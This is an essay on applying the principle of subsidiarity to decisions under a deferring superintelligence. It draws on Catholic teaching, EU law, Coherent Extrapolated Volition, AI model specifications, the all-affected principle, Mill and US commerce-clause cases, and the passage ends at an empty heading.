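# Subsidiarity under superintelligence: which decisions belong to individuals, communities or all of humanity

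## The principle of subsidiarity and what superintelligence does to it

Subsidiarity is the principle that decisions should stay at the lowest level able to handle them, and that anyone who wants to move a decision higher must justify doing so. A level means the person or group entitled to decide, whether an individual, a community, a state or region, or all of humanity. The principle is central to Catholic social teaching, has been in the European Union's treaties since 1992, and is now applied to global institutions by scholars of international law. It developed when knowledge and administrative ability were scarce and unevenly spread.

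A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human institution, would end much of that scarcity. Suppose there is a deferring superintelligence, one that acts on what people choose and not on its own view of what is best. If a village votes for one history syllabus and most of humanity would prefer another, the superintelligence cannot follow an instruction to do what people choose until someone has decided whose choice counts.

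Four examples show the range of decisions that subsidiarity has to cover. A person decides what to eat. A village decides what its school teaches, and the children who live with the result have no vote. A region decides whether parents may edit the genes of embryos, and the edited children will move away and pass the changes on to descendants in other regions. A group decides to launch self-replicating space probes, which build copies of themselves from whatever material they find and can't be called back after a few generations. Few people would want the whole world to vote on what one person eats, or to leave the probes to whoever builds them first. It is harder to find a rule that gives both of those answers and also covers the village and the region.

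### From Pius XI to Leo XIV

The idea of subsidiarity is much older than the word. In his book *Subsidiarity* (2025), the political philosopher Andreas Follesdal finds a version of it in the Confucian thinker Mencius. Mencius held that the family was responsible first for people unable to care for themselves, then the community, and only then the ruler, who had to keep granaries as a last resort. In Europe, the idea is usually traced to Johannes Althusius, a leader of the town of Emden around 1600. As Da Silva recounts in *Subsidiarity, States, and Intermediate Groups*, Emden was a Calvinist community in a Lutheran province of a Catholic empire, which gave Althusius good reason to care about limits on higher authorities. He saw communities as supports (in Latin, *subsidia*) for the needs of individuals.

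Pope Pius XI gave the principle its classic wording in paragraph 79 of *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), an encyclical, or letter of papal teaching, on the social order. He had just complained that individualism had wrecked the old associations and left only individuals and an overloaded state. He held that it is wrong to take from individuals what they can do by their own effort and give it to the community, and equally unjust to assign to a larger association what smaller ones can do. Social activity should help the members of society and "never destroy and absorb them". He added that a state freed from the distraction of lesser business does a better job of what only it can do.

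Pius conceded at the start of the same paragraph that conditions had changed, and that only large associations could now do many things that small ones once did. So the rule's application depends on what individuals and associations can do, which depends partly on the technology of the day.

European governments made the principle law in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. The present version, Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, applies in areas where the Union lacks exclusive competence, meaning sole authority to decide. In those areas, the Union may act only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aims of the proposed action through central, regional or local government, and if the Union can achieve them better because of the action's "scale or effects". According to the European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity*, the purpose is to protect the states' ability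 to take decisions and to act.

Jachtenfuchs and Krisch (2016), in *Subsidiarity in Global Governance*, criticise the wording because it presupposes agreement about aims, which a large and varied union often lacks. It also makes effectiveness the main criterion, and they expect this to shift powers towards the centre because higher levels are better placed to deal with many cross-border problems.

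Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026) restates in paragraphs 68 to 70 the older teaching that higher authorities should not supplant individuals, families and local communities, and that the state should step in when necessary without taking over permanently. Paragraph 71 adds that in the digital revolution "the highest level is not the State" but the major economic and technological actors, because they monopolise expertise, data and decision-making authority and set the terms on which other people gain access, visibility and economic opportunity. Leo wants independent checks on them, transparent algorithms, fair access to data and some means of recourse. In paragraph 72 he makes states and transnational institutions responsible for fair rules, so that schools, associations and local communities have a voice.

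Within weeks, the technology think tank ITIF objected in *Vatican's AI Monopolies Talk Risks Encouraging Bad Tech Policy* (2026) that concentration among AI firms also reflects economies of scale and the need to recover large research costs, and that "big is bad" is not part of Catholic social thought. This has some force as an answer to a complaint about market power. But paragraph 71 is mainly about who sets the terms for everyone else, and economies of scale are relevant to that only if being the most efficient provider gives a company the right to decide.

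Leo ranked these companies by what they know and control, regardless of whether they hold public office. By that measure, a superintelligence would rank above all of them.

### A presumption, a test and a duty to help

The principle has three parts, and they can come apart.

Subsidiarity presumes that decisions belong at the lower level. Follesdal calls this presumption rebuttable and puts the burden of argument on whoever wants to centralise. Like the presumption of innocence, it sets the default when the arguments are inconclusive, so the decision stays at the lower level. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch distinguish a weak and a strong version of subsidiarity by how good an argument must be to overturn the presumption. Under the weak version, any advantage of acting at a higher level is enough. The strong version allows centralisation only for weighty reasons in exceptional cases. They argue that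 the principle has an independent effect only in the strong version, where it overrides some good reasons for centralising.

Subsidiarity also includes a test for moving a matter to a higher level. In the general form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on federalism, authority rests with the member units unless a central unit would achieve certain goals more efficiently or effectively. Canada's Supreme Court uses a related test, considering whether the provinces are unable to deal with a problem. *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle* (Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli, 2015) gives pollution in rivers that cross provincial borders as the typical case.

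The remaining part of the principle is a duty to help. E-International Relations distinguishes negative subsidiarity, a ban on unnecessary action from above, from positive subsidiarity, which calls for action from above when smaller units cannot achieve certain ends alone. In the Catholic version, this help must leave the lower level in charge. For example, a ministry may find a physics teacher for a village school that lacks one, but it may not use the shortage as a reason to take over the school.

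### Why leave anything to the lower level

Follesdal argues for local self-government both because it gives better results and because people have a stake in governing themselves. He sets out both kinds of reason most compactly in *Subsidiarity and International Human-Rights Courts* (2016), a paper on when an international court should defer to a national democracy. He argues that democratic rule responds better over time to the interests of all members than other procedures do, and that people close to the circumstances are better equipped to judge which policies will serve those affected.

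The claims so far are about results, but the interests Follesdal has in mind include self-determination and non-domination (not living at the mercy of someone else's power) alongside basic needs and a fair share of the benefits of cooperation. Self-determination is unusual among these because nobody can supply it from outside. An expert might feed a village better than the village feeds itself, but a village governed by an expert is not governing itself. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli make the related point that individuals have an interest in controlling the institutions that shape their values, goals and expectations, including how fast and in what direction those institutions change.

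Follesdal stops short of claiming that self-government has value in itself. The six families of justification in his 2025 book (immunity, non-domination, freedom, efficiency, perfectionist justice and legitimacy) all rest on what authority does for individual people. He reports, but does not endorse, the complaint that subsidiarity ignores any intrinsic value that institutions have. On Follesdal's reading, Aristotle went further and held that membership in a political community is part of a full human life. This difference may not matter much for sorting decisions, because on either view self-government is a good that a more capable outsider cannot deliver.

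Superintelligence could therefore weaken the argument from results much more than the argument from self-government. The argument from results depends on local people having some advantage in knowledge or responsiveness, and a system that understood the village better than the villagers do might eliminate that advantage. This would not affect the argument from self-government, which doesn't depend on the villagers governing well.

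### Everything up, or everything down

Suppose first that people treat the superintelligence as the top level, as Leo treats the platforms. Then a higher level could do the job better in every case. The system could plan a healthier diet than the eater would and a better curriculum than the village's teachers would. It could write more careful rules for embryo editing than the region's health ministry and design safer probes than the group's engineers.

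A defender of the European formula can reply that Article 5(3) also requires that the lower level be unable to do the job *sufficiently*. A village that teaches all its children to read is doing the job sufficiently by any ordinary standard, so it keeps its school however brilliant the alternative. This reply works as long as the standard stays fixed, but standards of adequacy tend to follow what is possible. A doctor who practised today exactly as good doctors did in 1931 would soon lose the right to practise. Similarly, once some schools teach every child calculus by the age of ten, teaching only reading starts to look like neglect, and Pius's concession about changed conditions becomes an argument for taking the school away from the village. Decisions could move to the highest level one by one in this way without anyone having seized power.

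A better reply is that a superintelligence that defers to people is not a level at all. Levels consist of people entitled to decide, and the system is a tool that should serve each level equally well. But then a village council has the same forecasts, legal drafting and engineering as a world assembly, so every level passes the test. Because subsidiarity presumes that the lowest level should decide, every decision stays there, including whether to launch the probes, since a small group with a superintelligence's help can launch them competently. The same test therefore sends even a person's choice of lunch to the top if the superintelligence counts as a level, and leaves the settlement of the galaxy to whoever first asks the system to do it if it doesn't.

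Equal service to the village and the world assembly is an idealisation. Computing power and energy are physical resources, and an assembly with a million times the village's share would again be more capable than the village. But that gap would result from an earlier decision about how to divide these resources, so it would be circular to cite it as a reason to let the assembly decide.

The Canadian version of the test fails especially clearly. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli ask what should happen when a province is able to meet an objective but unwilling to. In existing federations, inability and unwillingness are mixed, and governments can argue about how much each contributes. When every level of government can call on a superintelligence, inability mostly disappears. If a village's children then learn no evolutionary biology, the village has chosen that, and a test of ability can't determine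 whether the choice should stand.

The reference to effects is one part of Article 5(3) that still applies. Even a well-advised village has no authority over the next village, and edited genes will reach other regions even if the clinics do flawless work. Spillover, meaning effects on people outside the level that took a decision, remains a reason to move the decision to a higher level, though not a purely factual one. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli imagine a province that attracts businesses with low taxes. Its neighbours now struggle to pay for redistribution and consider themselves harmed, but the province rejects redistribution as an aim and may see no harm.

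### Deciding and carrying out

The trouble arises because the usual tests blur the difference between deciding which ends to pursue and what to give up for them, and finding and applying the means. Treating these together made sense when ability was scarce, because a village where nobody knew any physics was in no position to choose between physics courses. The legal scholar Gareth Davies complained in 2006, in a passage that Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli quote, that subsidiarity in Europe takes the Community's goals for granted and "simply asks who should be the one to do the implementing work". A superintelligence could do that work for every level, but who should set the goals would remain an open question.

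A superintelligence's skill at carrying out decisions doesn't settle which decisions to make. It can design the diet that adds the most years to a person's life or the one that person enjoys most, but being able to do both is no reason to prefer either. It can write a curriculum around a village's own language or around the skills that employers in the capital want. It can make embryo editing safe, but a region would still have to decide whether parents may select for height. Engineering good space probes doesn't settle whether anyone should fill the galaxy with machines, or who should decide.

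A council that asks for history to be "taught well" has decided very little, and whoever fills in the details will choose whose history is taught. If a superintelligent system fills them in, the council approves a finished curriculum once a year and has formal authority but little real say. In paragraph 70 of the Vatican's 2026 letter, Pope Leo warns against presenting people with "decisions that have already been taken". The duty to help without replacing was mostly a question of budgets while help was scarce, but it now becomes the most important part of the principle. It would require the system to identify the choices that depend on values and return them to the council.

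The European Court of Human Rights offers a rough precedent. It allows states a "margin of appreciation", some room to judge for themselves how certain rights apply. According to Follesdal, it generally does so only after national authorities have actually weighed the restriction of a right against its purpose. It is hard to say whether a council that had left all the weighing to an AI would qualify for the same deference.

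Some theorists would take this as confirmation that the principle was never much use. Da Silva (2023) argues in *Subsidiarity and the Allocation of Governmental Powers* that subsidiarity as such is not a useful guide to allocating powers. Follesdal concedes much of this, writing that the principle helps only when the ultimate objectives are given. This limit was easy to overlook between human institutions, because asking who was able to do a job often settled who should do it.

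The strong version of subsidiarity that Jachtenfuchs and Krisch describe can survive superintelligence. They suggest grounding it in the risk that higher institutions will abuse their power and in the claims of democracy and self-determination, and neither ground requires the lower level to be any good at the task. Under this version, someone who wants to move decisions about embryo editing from the region to humanity has to point to the descendants who will carry the genes elsewhere, and someone who wants to stop a single group from launching probes has to point to the people who would live with the consequences. They can no longer argue that the higher level would do the job better, since every level would do it equally well with the same help.

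## How existing proposals divide decisions between levels

Designers of AI meant to serve many people have to decide whose wishes count on which question, and they have mostly done this without mentioning subsidiarity. The most ambitious attempt is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should do what people would agree on wanting if they knew more and had thought longer. Unlike a superintelligence that defers to people, one following CEV acts on a prediction of what they would choose. Both need a way to tell which decisions belong to humanity, a village or a person, and CEV relies mostly on agreement to do this.

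### Extrapolate, compare, act

The procedure starts with individuals. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, though his volition, meaning what he would want if he knew the facts, is box B. The system would make such predictions for everyone alive, correcting for ignorance, hasty thinking and desires people wish they didn't have. It would also model how people would change one another's minds. It would have to track how uncertain each prediction is, whether the predicted wishes contradict each other, and how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

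The system then looks for coherence, which Yudkowsky defines as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes without strong opposition. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. The system has more freedom to act when there is more agreement. Yudkowsky wants it to be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no,'" so it needs less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards a particular future.

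Where people's wishes don't cohere, the system should not interfere. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later encyclopedia article on the proposal, gives an example. Suppose the system finds that people everywhere want not to be destroyed by a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, but that their wishes about pizza toppings vary widely. It should then stop the paperclip maximiser and not interfere with the toppings.

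In subsidiarity terms, the test assigns survival to humanity as a whole and leaves pizza toppings to individuals. Its attraction is that nobody has to list which decisions belong at which level. But individuals keep the choice of toppings only because people happen to disagree about them. If everyone's extrapolated wishes converged on plain cheese for all, the test would give no reason to let anyone choose mushrooms.

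### The background rules Yudkowsky left out

Yudkowsky suggested that humanity's volition should choose "a small set of universal background rules" for everyone and leave individuals to live as they like within them. He was thinking of something closer to laws of nature than to legislation. One current background rule, which he would like to replace, is that people age, weaken and die. He thought people should be able to understand the rules, predict their effects and learn all of them in a reasonable time.

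Yudkowsky nevertheless kept this division out of what he called the initial dynamic, the program that runs first and works out what humanity would like to replace it with. He wrote that the background rules were guesses and would complicate the program. They matter only if humanity wants to live under its own extrapolated volition, and a decent program should be able to derive them anyway. They would also be hard to get rid of, since it is easier to add a rule later than to remove one from the foundations. He applied this last argument to his rules about coherence as well. A requirement to compromise is nearly impossible to abolish if abolishing it takes a compromise, so he would keep those rules in the initial dynamic only if they didn't obstruct later improvements. Sorting decisions by agreement is therefore provisional even within CEV.

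He starts with humanity rather than individuals out of the same caution. A system that granted each person their own wish would permanently lock in the programmers' decisions about who counts as a person and how people's wishes interact. Infants are his hardest case, because a six-month-old's own extrapolated wishes might not include growing up into a human adult, and a purely individual system would have to ignore everyone else who wants that for the child. He argued that a collective system can turn itself into an individual one if people want that, but not the reverse.

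CEV reverses subsidiarity's presumption in favour of the lower level. Yudkowsky starts with every decision at the top and expects most of them to be sent back down. His argument about reversibility is convincing for software whose basic rules nobody can edit, but less convincing for power in general, because those who hold power at the centre have reasons to keep it. He conceded that 80% of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%.

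### Whether agreement is the right test

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023), a paper on steering powerful institutions and AI by what people want, uses separate scales for how many people a matter concerns and how far they agree about it. The wish that Alice should have no back pain concerns Alice, while a wish about the Earth's average temperature concerns everyone. On the scale of agreement, almost everyone shares the wish that humans should not all die next year, but people are divided over whether Nigeria or China should have the largest economy. Arbital's pizza example works because people happen to agree about the threat to everyone and disagree about the private matter.

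Agreement about private matters is a problem for CEV. Suppose nearly everyone, perhaps including people who smoke now, would want nobody to smoke if they had enough information and time to think. Yudkowsky thinks that among humans, a smoker who has heard the argument and still disagrees should have the final say, because people are bad at predicting each other and too fond of meddling. But he adds that different precautions apply to a superintelligence, so the smoker's refusal might not be final.

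Yudkowsky's preference for "no" over "yes" makes this worse. It protects people from being pushed into one particular future, but banning a single habit rules out only a small share of possible futures, so by his reckoning it takes relatively little agreement. People would be better protected from being forced to eat mushrooms than from being forbidden to eat them. Those who love mushrooms could object, and strong objections count for a lot, but Yudkowsky gives no formula for weighing a few thousand people devoted to a practice against billions who mildly dislike it.

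Strength of feeling can also help the people who want to interfere. Arbital argues that a small group strongly opposed to hurting animals should be able to prevent it, since few other people would gain much from it. That is appealing because the animals are the ones who suffer. But the same reasoning would help a small sect that can't bear its neighbours' rituals, which is a nosy preference, meaning a preference about how other people live their own lives. (Thomas Cederborg has raised the nastier case of people who want others to suffer.)

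A defender of CEV could reply that wiser people would want to be left alone and would leave others alone too. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want emergency first aid from the system and would prefer to make their other decisions themselves. He may be right, but the system would then protect the smoker only if people widely shared a view about which decisions belong to individuals.

Disagreement about joint matters causes the opposite problem. If the system does nothing about self-replicating space probes, whoever launches them first decides for everybody, so inaction favours the launchers. Inaction is neutral on a matter like pizza toppings because each eater decides only for themselves.

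In an example from Arbital's article, two people ask for juice, but the helper can bring only one kind. The helper should look for a juice that both would like. Failing that, the helper should pick one that one person likes and the other doesn't mind, and flip a coin or use a similar method to decide whose preference wins. This is sensible, though few people would accept a coin toss about the probes. Coherence also can't show when a way of settling a disagreement is needed. Someone first has to notice that only one kind of juice can be brought. If each person can have their own juice, or even their own universe, as some have proposed, no coin toss is needed.

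Yudkowsky's more promising instruction for such cases is that the system should leave options open and wait for a decision where humanity's future course is unpredictable. For pizza, this is the same as leaving things alone. For the probes, the two instructions conflict, because a launch closes options for everyone else and the system would have to prevent it to keep them open. Choosing between the instructions requires knowing how a launch would affect other people, which can't be inferred from how much people agree about launching.

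CEV also gives no separate weight to the village as a group. If the villagers agree on a history syllabus and humanity as a whole does not, the system finds no coherence and does nothing, so the village keeps its syllabus by default. If humanity did agree on a different syllabus, the villagers would count only as a few hundred dissenters among billions. The system could instead measure agreement within the village, but someone would first have to decide that the village was the right group to ask.

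### Global and local targets

Konya and colleagues provide for smaller groups. They imagine a table with a row for each person alive and a column for each statement about the future, such as a desired temperature or a new design for a city. The number in each cell records how well that statement fits what that person wants. A global alignment system, such as the United Nations, aims at the whole table. A local one, such as a town government, should aim only at the rows of the people it affects. A global system might consist of many local ones.

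In this scheme, choosing a level means choosing a set of rows. The paper does not specify how to combine those rows into a decision, so a town with two equally popular plans for its high street would still need a voting rule.

Choosing rows by who is affected comes closer to the spillover test than CEV does, but the scheme chooses them for a whole system, and subsidiarity has to assign each decision to a level. A town government mostly affects the town, so its rows are fairly obvious. A superintelligence may affect everyone, and Konya and colleagues think it is probably best aligned with the full will of humanity. If that applied to everything the system did, the whole world would have a say in the village's syllabus. The researchers say they don't oppose local agency, but protecting it would mean working out who is affected by each decision the system helps with.

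They also calculate that people would fill in only 0.04% of the table if each person contributed one statement and everyone then spent a whole year judging statements at ten seconds each. Someone therefore has to choose which questions to ask, and whom to ask. A superintelligence could predict the missing answers, but a villager whose answer it predicted would not have taken part in the decision.

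Since 2023, some communities have written their own AI policies, while OpenAI has asked the public about rules that apply everywhere. The company's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave, and its September 2025 revision included several improvements based on public input from a "Collective Alignment" process, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. In the terms of the 2023 paper, this was a global exercise because the answers went into one document for everybody. It was also only a consultation. Anyone at the company can propose changes, and a group of people from across its departments approves the final version, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

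### The chain of command in current models

The Model Spec also already divides authority through what OpenAI calls the chain of command. Since September 2025 it has had five ranks, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. When instructions conflict, the model follows the higher rank. No one can override a root rule in a conversation, and neither developers nor users can override system rules. Developers, the businesses and programmers who build products on the model, can change much of its behaviour. Users can direct the model within the limits set by the higher ranks.

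Most of the rules OpenAI fixes at the top level are prohibitions. They forbid the model to help with catastrophic or physical harm, break the law or undermine the chain of command, so it refuses a user who asks for help making a bomb. Below these rules are defaults that apply until someone changes them. For example, the model avoids being abusive by default, but a user who asks for a mocking "roast" can generally have one. Hints from the context can change the model's tone and style, but a user who wants it to depart from its usual standards of truthfulness and objectivity has to say so explicitly.

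OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on October 29, 2026. One of them is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This is close to the duty to help without taking over. The updated document keeps a chain of command in which the company sets boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the old and new texts and finds them philosophically and practically similar. The revision does rely more on the model's own judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's values to act well in situations their instructions don't cover, which would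 include much of what a village council would leave to the system.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, uses a similar arrangement. Anthropic sets the outer limits, operators (businesses that build on the model) adjust behaviour within them, and users adjust it further where operators allow. Operators cannot override some protections for users. For example, Claude should always tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. Anthropic bases its priority over operators and users on its legal responsibility for the model, not on any claim to special wisdom.

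These arrangements resemble subsidiarity in some ways. OpenAI fixes only a few rules, lets lower levels adjust the rest, and says it limits intellectual freedom only where it believes this is necessary for the broad range of people who use its models. It also declines to make benefiting humanity a goal that the model pursues for itself, because the company would then be deciding moral questions for everyone. A deferring superintelligence would also need to avoid deciding those questions for everyone.

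In the Model Spec, higher-ranked instructions override lower-ranked ones, so a developer can forbid a homework tutor to discuss politics without giving the pupil any reason. This ranking is compatible with subsidiarity, which governs when the higher level may issue instructions. European Union law also prevails over conflicting national law, but Article 5(3) limits when the Union may act, and national governments can go to court to enforce that limit. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI judges for itself whether a restriction is necessary, and a user who disagrees can send feedback or use another company's model.

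Some restrictions in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) would do well under an independent test. Bombs hurt people outside the conversation, which justifies a rule against helping to build them that no user can change. Other restrictions have weaker grounds. In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section that discourages the model from encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on it. This may well be good for people, but an adult who wants an AI companion that encourages such reliance is making a choice mostly about their own life. Under the strong version of subsidiarity, OpenAI would have to show why that choice shouldn't stay with them. It might point to the effects on families, or to the difficulty of telling adults from children. The *Model Spec* also lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among the company's aims. That aim is understandable, but it serves the higher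 level, and subsidiarity allows a higher level to take over a decision only for the sake of the people below.

The ranks are commercial roles. A village can write the rules for its school's AI tutor if it becomes a developer or hires one. It then has authority over the tutor's users because it runs the product, but a neighbouring village that suffers from the result has no rank.

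## The argument that every choice affects everyone

One way to help the neighbouring village is to give it a say over the AI tutor because the tutor affects it. Many democratic theorists defend a general version of this idea, the all-affected principle that people affected by a decision should share in making it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the intuition that people should want a say in decisions that "significantly affect" their lives, since without one they are likely to face forces they can hardly control.

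Without the word "significantly", the principle supports an argument for sending every decision to the top:

1. Everyone affected by a decision should share in making it.
2. Every decision affects everyone to some degree.
3. So everyone should share in making every decision.

If this argument works, subsidiarity leaves no decisions to individuals or communities, and all of humanity should vote on one person's lunch as well as on self-replicating probes. The political philosopher Robert Goodin came close to accepting this conclusion as an ideal. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), he wrote that the all-affected principle would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". His reason is that the people a decision affects depend on which option wins, so nobody can list them until the vote is over. The only way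 to avoid this circularity is to include everyone whom any possible option might affect. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that this is the only coherent reading, but concludes that the principle then can't draw boundaries between groups of voters, which is what people wanted it for.

Until now, the second premise has been hard to use in practice, and decisions have stayed local in large part because people could not trace their distant effects. Nobody can show that a stranger's lunch changes the price of bread abroad. A superintelligence might be able to. It could also estimate what the stranger's diet will cost the health service in thirty years and which friends will copy it. Some effects, such as those that pass through the weather, may stay unpredictable for any forecaster, but an objector needs only a few good estimates to meet subsidiarity's burden of proof.

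### Mill's reply

John Stuart Mill raised a version of this argument against himself in chapter 4 of *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society has jurisdiction over conduct that harms other people's interests, but not over what an adult does that affects only himself or consenting others. He expected many people to reject this distinction because "no person is an entirely isolated being". They would argue that someone who wastes his money harms those he supports, that someone who ruins his health may become a burden on others, and that even a vice with no direct victims sets a bad example.

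Mill conceded nearly all of this, but replied that private conduct becomes society's business when it leads someone to violate a "distinct and assignable obligation" to somebody else. If a man drinks away the money he owes, the law may punish him for failing his creditors, and he would be just as much to blame if he had put their money into a prudent investment. Similarly, no one should be punished simply for being drunk, but a policeman may be punished for being drunk on duty. Mill called the remaining harm "constructive" injury. It comes from conduct that breaks no specific duty to the public and perceptibly hurts no identifiable person except the one who acts. He thought society could bear this harm for the sake of freedom.

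A superintelligence would weaken the half of this reply about perceptible hurts, because it could detect very small ones and identify the people involved. It could calculate, for instance, that a particular taxpayer will pay two cents more because a particular stranger never exercises. It would not weaken the half about obligations. The drinker owes his creditors money because he borrowed it, but the stranger has borrowed nothing from the taxpayer and doesn't owe him the two cents, however precisely they are measured.

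The reply therefore depends on a prior account of who owes what to whom. Mill says that some interests ought to count as rights, either by law or by tacit understanding, which leaves room for a legislature to invent a duty to stay healthy and treat every unhealthy meal as a breach of it. He had met a similar claim from the secretary of the Alliance, a society campaigning to ban alcohol, who wrote that the drink trade invaded his "social rights" by creating disorder, raising his taxes and surrounding his path with dangers. Mill answered that this amounted to a right to have everyone else behave exactly as they ought, which would leave no freedom at all, except perhaps to hold opinions in secret. That is a good reason to reject the Alliance's list of duties, but it doesn't supply a better list.

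Mill also accepted that small acts can add up. He thought the law might guarantee a weekly day of rest, because each person who works on Sundays puts pressure on others to do the same, and if everyone did, they would do seven days' work for six days' wages. He denied that this could justify restricting what people do with their leisure. American judges later had to decide how far this kind of reasoning can go, starting with a case about a farmer's wheat.

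### Wheat and guns

The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce "among the several States" and leaves most other matters to the states. Any local activity that affects the national economy is therefore a candidate for federal control. The Supreme Court made the broadest use of this reasoning in *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942). Roscoe Filburn had a small dairy and poultry farm in Ohio, where he also grew some wheat. He sold part of it and used the rest for animal feed, flour and seed. A federal programme to support wheat prices allotted him 11.1 acres for the 1941 crop. He sowed 23 acres, harvested 239 extra bushels and faced a penalty of $117.11. The penalty covered all the excess wheat, including any he meant to use at home.

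The Court upheld the penalty unanimously in an opinion by Justice Jackson. A farmer who grows his own wheat doesn't buy any, so even grain that never leaves the farm lowers demand, and it may be sold if prices rise. Filburn's contribution was trivial, but that did not exempt him because, "taken together with that of many others similarly situated," it was far from trivial. The amount of wheat used on farms varied by more than 20% of average production, enough to undermine a scheme that was holding the price at about $1.16 a bushel while the world price was 40 cents. Jackson also dropped an older distinction between direct effects on commerce, which Congress could regulate, and indirect ones, which it could not.

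Some of the people affected by the quotas voted on them directly. The quotas took effect unless more than a third of the voting growers opposed them, and 81% voted in favour. People who bought bread had an interest in cheap wheat, but they had a say only through Congress.

In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to extend Congress's power over interstate commerce any further. A San Antonio high school senior had brought a concealed handgun to school, and federal prosecutors charged him under a 1990 law against guns in school zones. The government argued that guns in schools affect interstate commerce because they lead to violent crime, which raises insurance costs across the country and discourages travel. It also argued that guns disrupt learning, and that pupils who learn less become less productive citizens, which harms the national economy.

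Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that accepting this chain would require the Court to "pile inference upon inference" until Congress could regulate anything, though he did not say that any link was false. If Congress could control whatever affects productivity, it could control marriage, divorce and child custody. It could also impose a national curriculum on local schools, since what schools teach affects how much children learn. With a longer chain, the village's syllabus would become a global matter.

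Part of this reasoning would no longer hold if a superintelligence existed. Rehnquist noted that Congress had made no findings that might have helped the Court evaluate an effect not "visible to the naked eye". Congress added such findings to the law in 1994, though the government did not rely on them in court. A superintelligence could write much better findings for almost any activity, with an estimate and a margin of error for every link in the causal chain. Effects that now seem to depend on a pile of inferences would then seem to have been measured.

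Another part of Rehnquist's argument would survive. He reasoned that a list of federal powers implies that some powers were left off it, so a reading of one power that leaves the states nothing must be mistaken. Likewise, a test meant to divide decisions between levels fails if it assigns them all to the same level. This is a sound reason to reject the conclusion that everyone should share in every decision, but it doesn't show where the boundary lies. Rehnquist distinguished growing wheat, which is economic activity, from carrying a gun, which is not, and admitted that the Court's formulas were not precise. He borrowed an image from an earlier judge, Learned Hand, who had called society "an elastic medium which transmits all tremors throughout its territory" and said the only question was how big they were.

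### How large an effect counts

The most common repair is to limit the all-affected principle to large effects. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, say such a repair must specify whether any interest counts or only especially significant ones, and whether people must be actually, probably or possibly affected. Warren's word "significantly" leaves both questions open. *Equity Social Justice and the All Affected Principle* is more definite, counting only people's essential interests in self-development and self-determination. On that version, the descendants of edited embryos plainly have a claim over their own genes, but nobody has a claim over what someone else eats for an ordinary lunch.

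A milder fix would let everyone take part but give them unequal votes. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that if the right to take part rests on interests, it is far from obvious that everyone's right should be equal. Suppose votes were proportional to stakes, and a person's stake in their own lunch were 1. If each of eight billion other people had a stake of one hundred-millionth, together they would hold 80 votes and could choose the meal. If each had a stake of one ten-billionth, they would hold 0.8 votes and the person eating would win. The right to choose one's own lunch shouldn't depend on the tenth decimal place of an estimate. In practice the tiny stakes would often conflict and partly cancel out, but a right that relies on strangers disagreeing with each other has the same weakness as CEV.

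Setting a minimum size for each person's stake avoids that problem, but it would exempt most pollution, since one car journey does no noticeable harm to anyone. In *Wickard*, the court dealt with this by adding up all acts of the same kind. That is reasonable for wheat and exhaust fumes, but the result depends on how broadly one defines the kind. One person's beef sandwich has a trivial effect, but it seems to become a global matter if it is counted as part of everyone's beef consumption, which is a large source of greenhouse gases.

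The world has a reason to limit total emissions, but it can do so without dictating individual choices. The people affected by warming can decide how much of it to accept and put a price on emissions, leaving each person to decide whether a sandwich is worth the extra cost. Filburn had a little of this freedom because he could grow extra wheat if he paid a penalty, but at 49 cents a bushel, the penalty was more than the world price of wheat.

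### Harm and mere dislike

Some effects shouldn't count, however large they are. A devout community may suffer more from knowing that its neighbours eat pork than from their traffic noise. Mill used this example to test his principle, and he accepted that the disgust was sincere. He argued that a person's feeling for his own opinion and another person's offence at it no more deserve equal weight than an owner's desire to keep his purse and a thief's desire to take it. If offence were enough to justify a ban, each religion could suppress the others wherever it had a majority.

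This line could be kept even if a superintelligence showed that offence does bodily damage, for example that the neighbours' pork raises a believer's blood pressure and shortens her life by a week. One way is to ask whether the harm depends on her opinion of what they eat. Smoke from their kitchen would damage her lungs whatever she thought of pork, but her blood pressure rises only because she knows what they are eating and condemns it. Effects that depend in this way on a nosy preference give her a reason to look away or to try to persuade the neighbours, but they don't give her a vote on what they eat.

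This filter removes many claims, including most of the objections outsiders might have to the village's syllabus. It is controversial. The economist Amartya Sen proved that protecting even a few personal choices can conflict with preferences that everyone shares. The filter is also harder to apply to cruelty. A person upset by a neighbour's treatment of a dog has a nosy preference, but the dog would be in pain even without that preference, so the claim to intervene rests on the dog's interests and not on the onlooker's distress.

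### Counting the cost of deciding together

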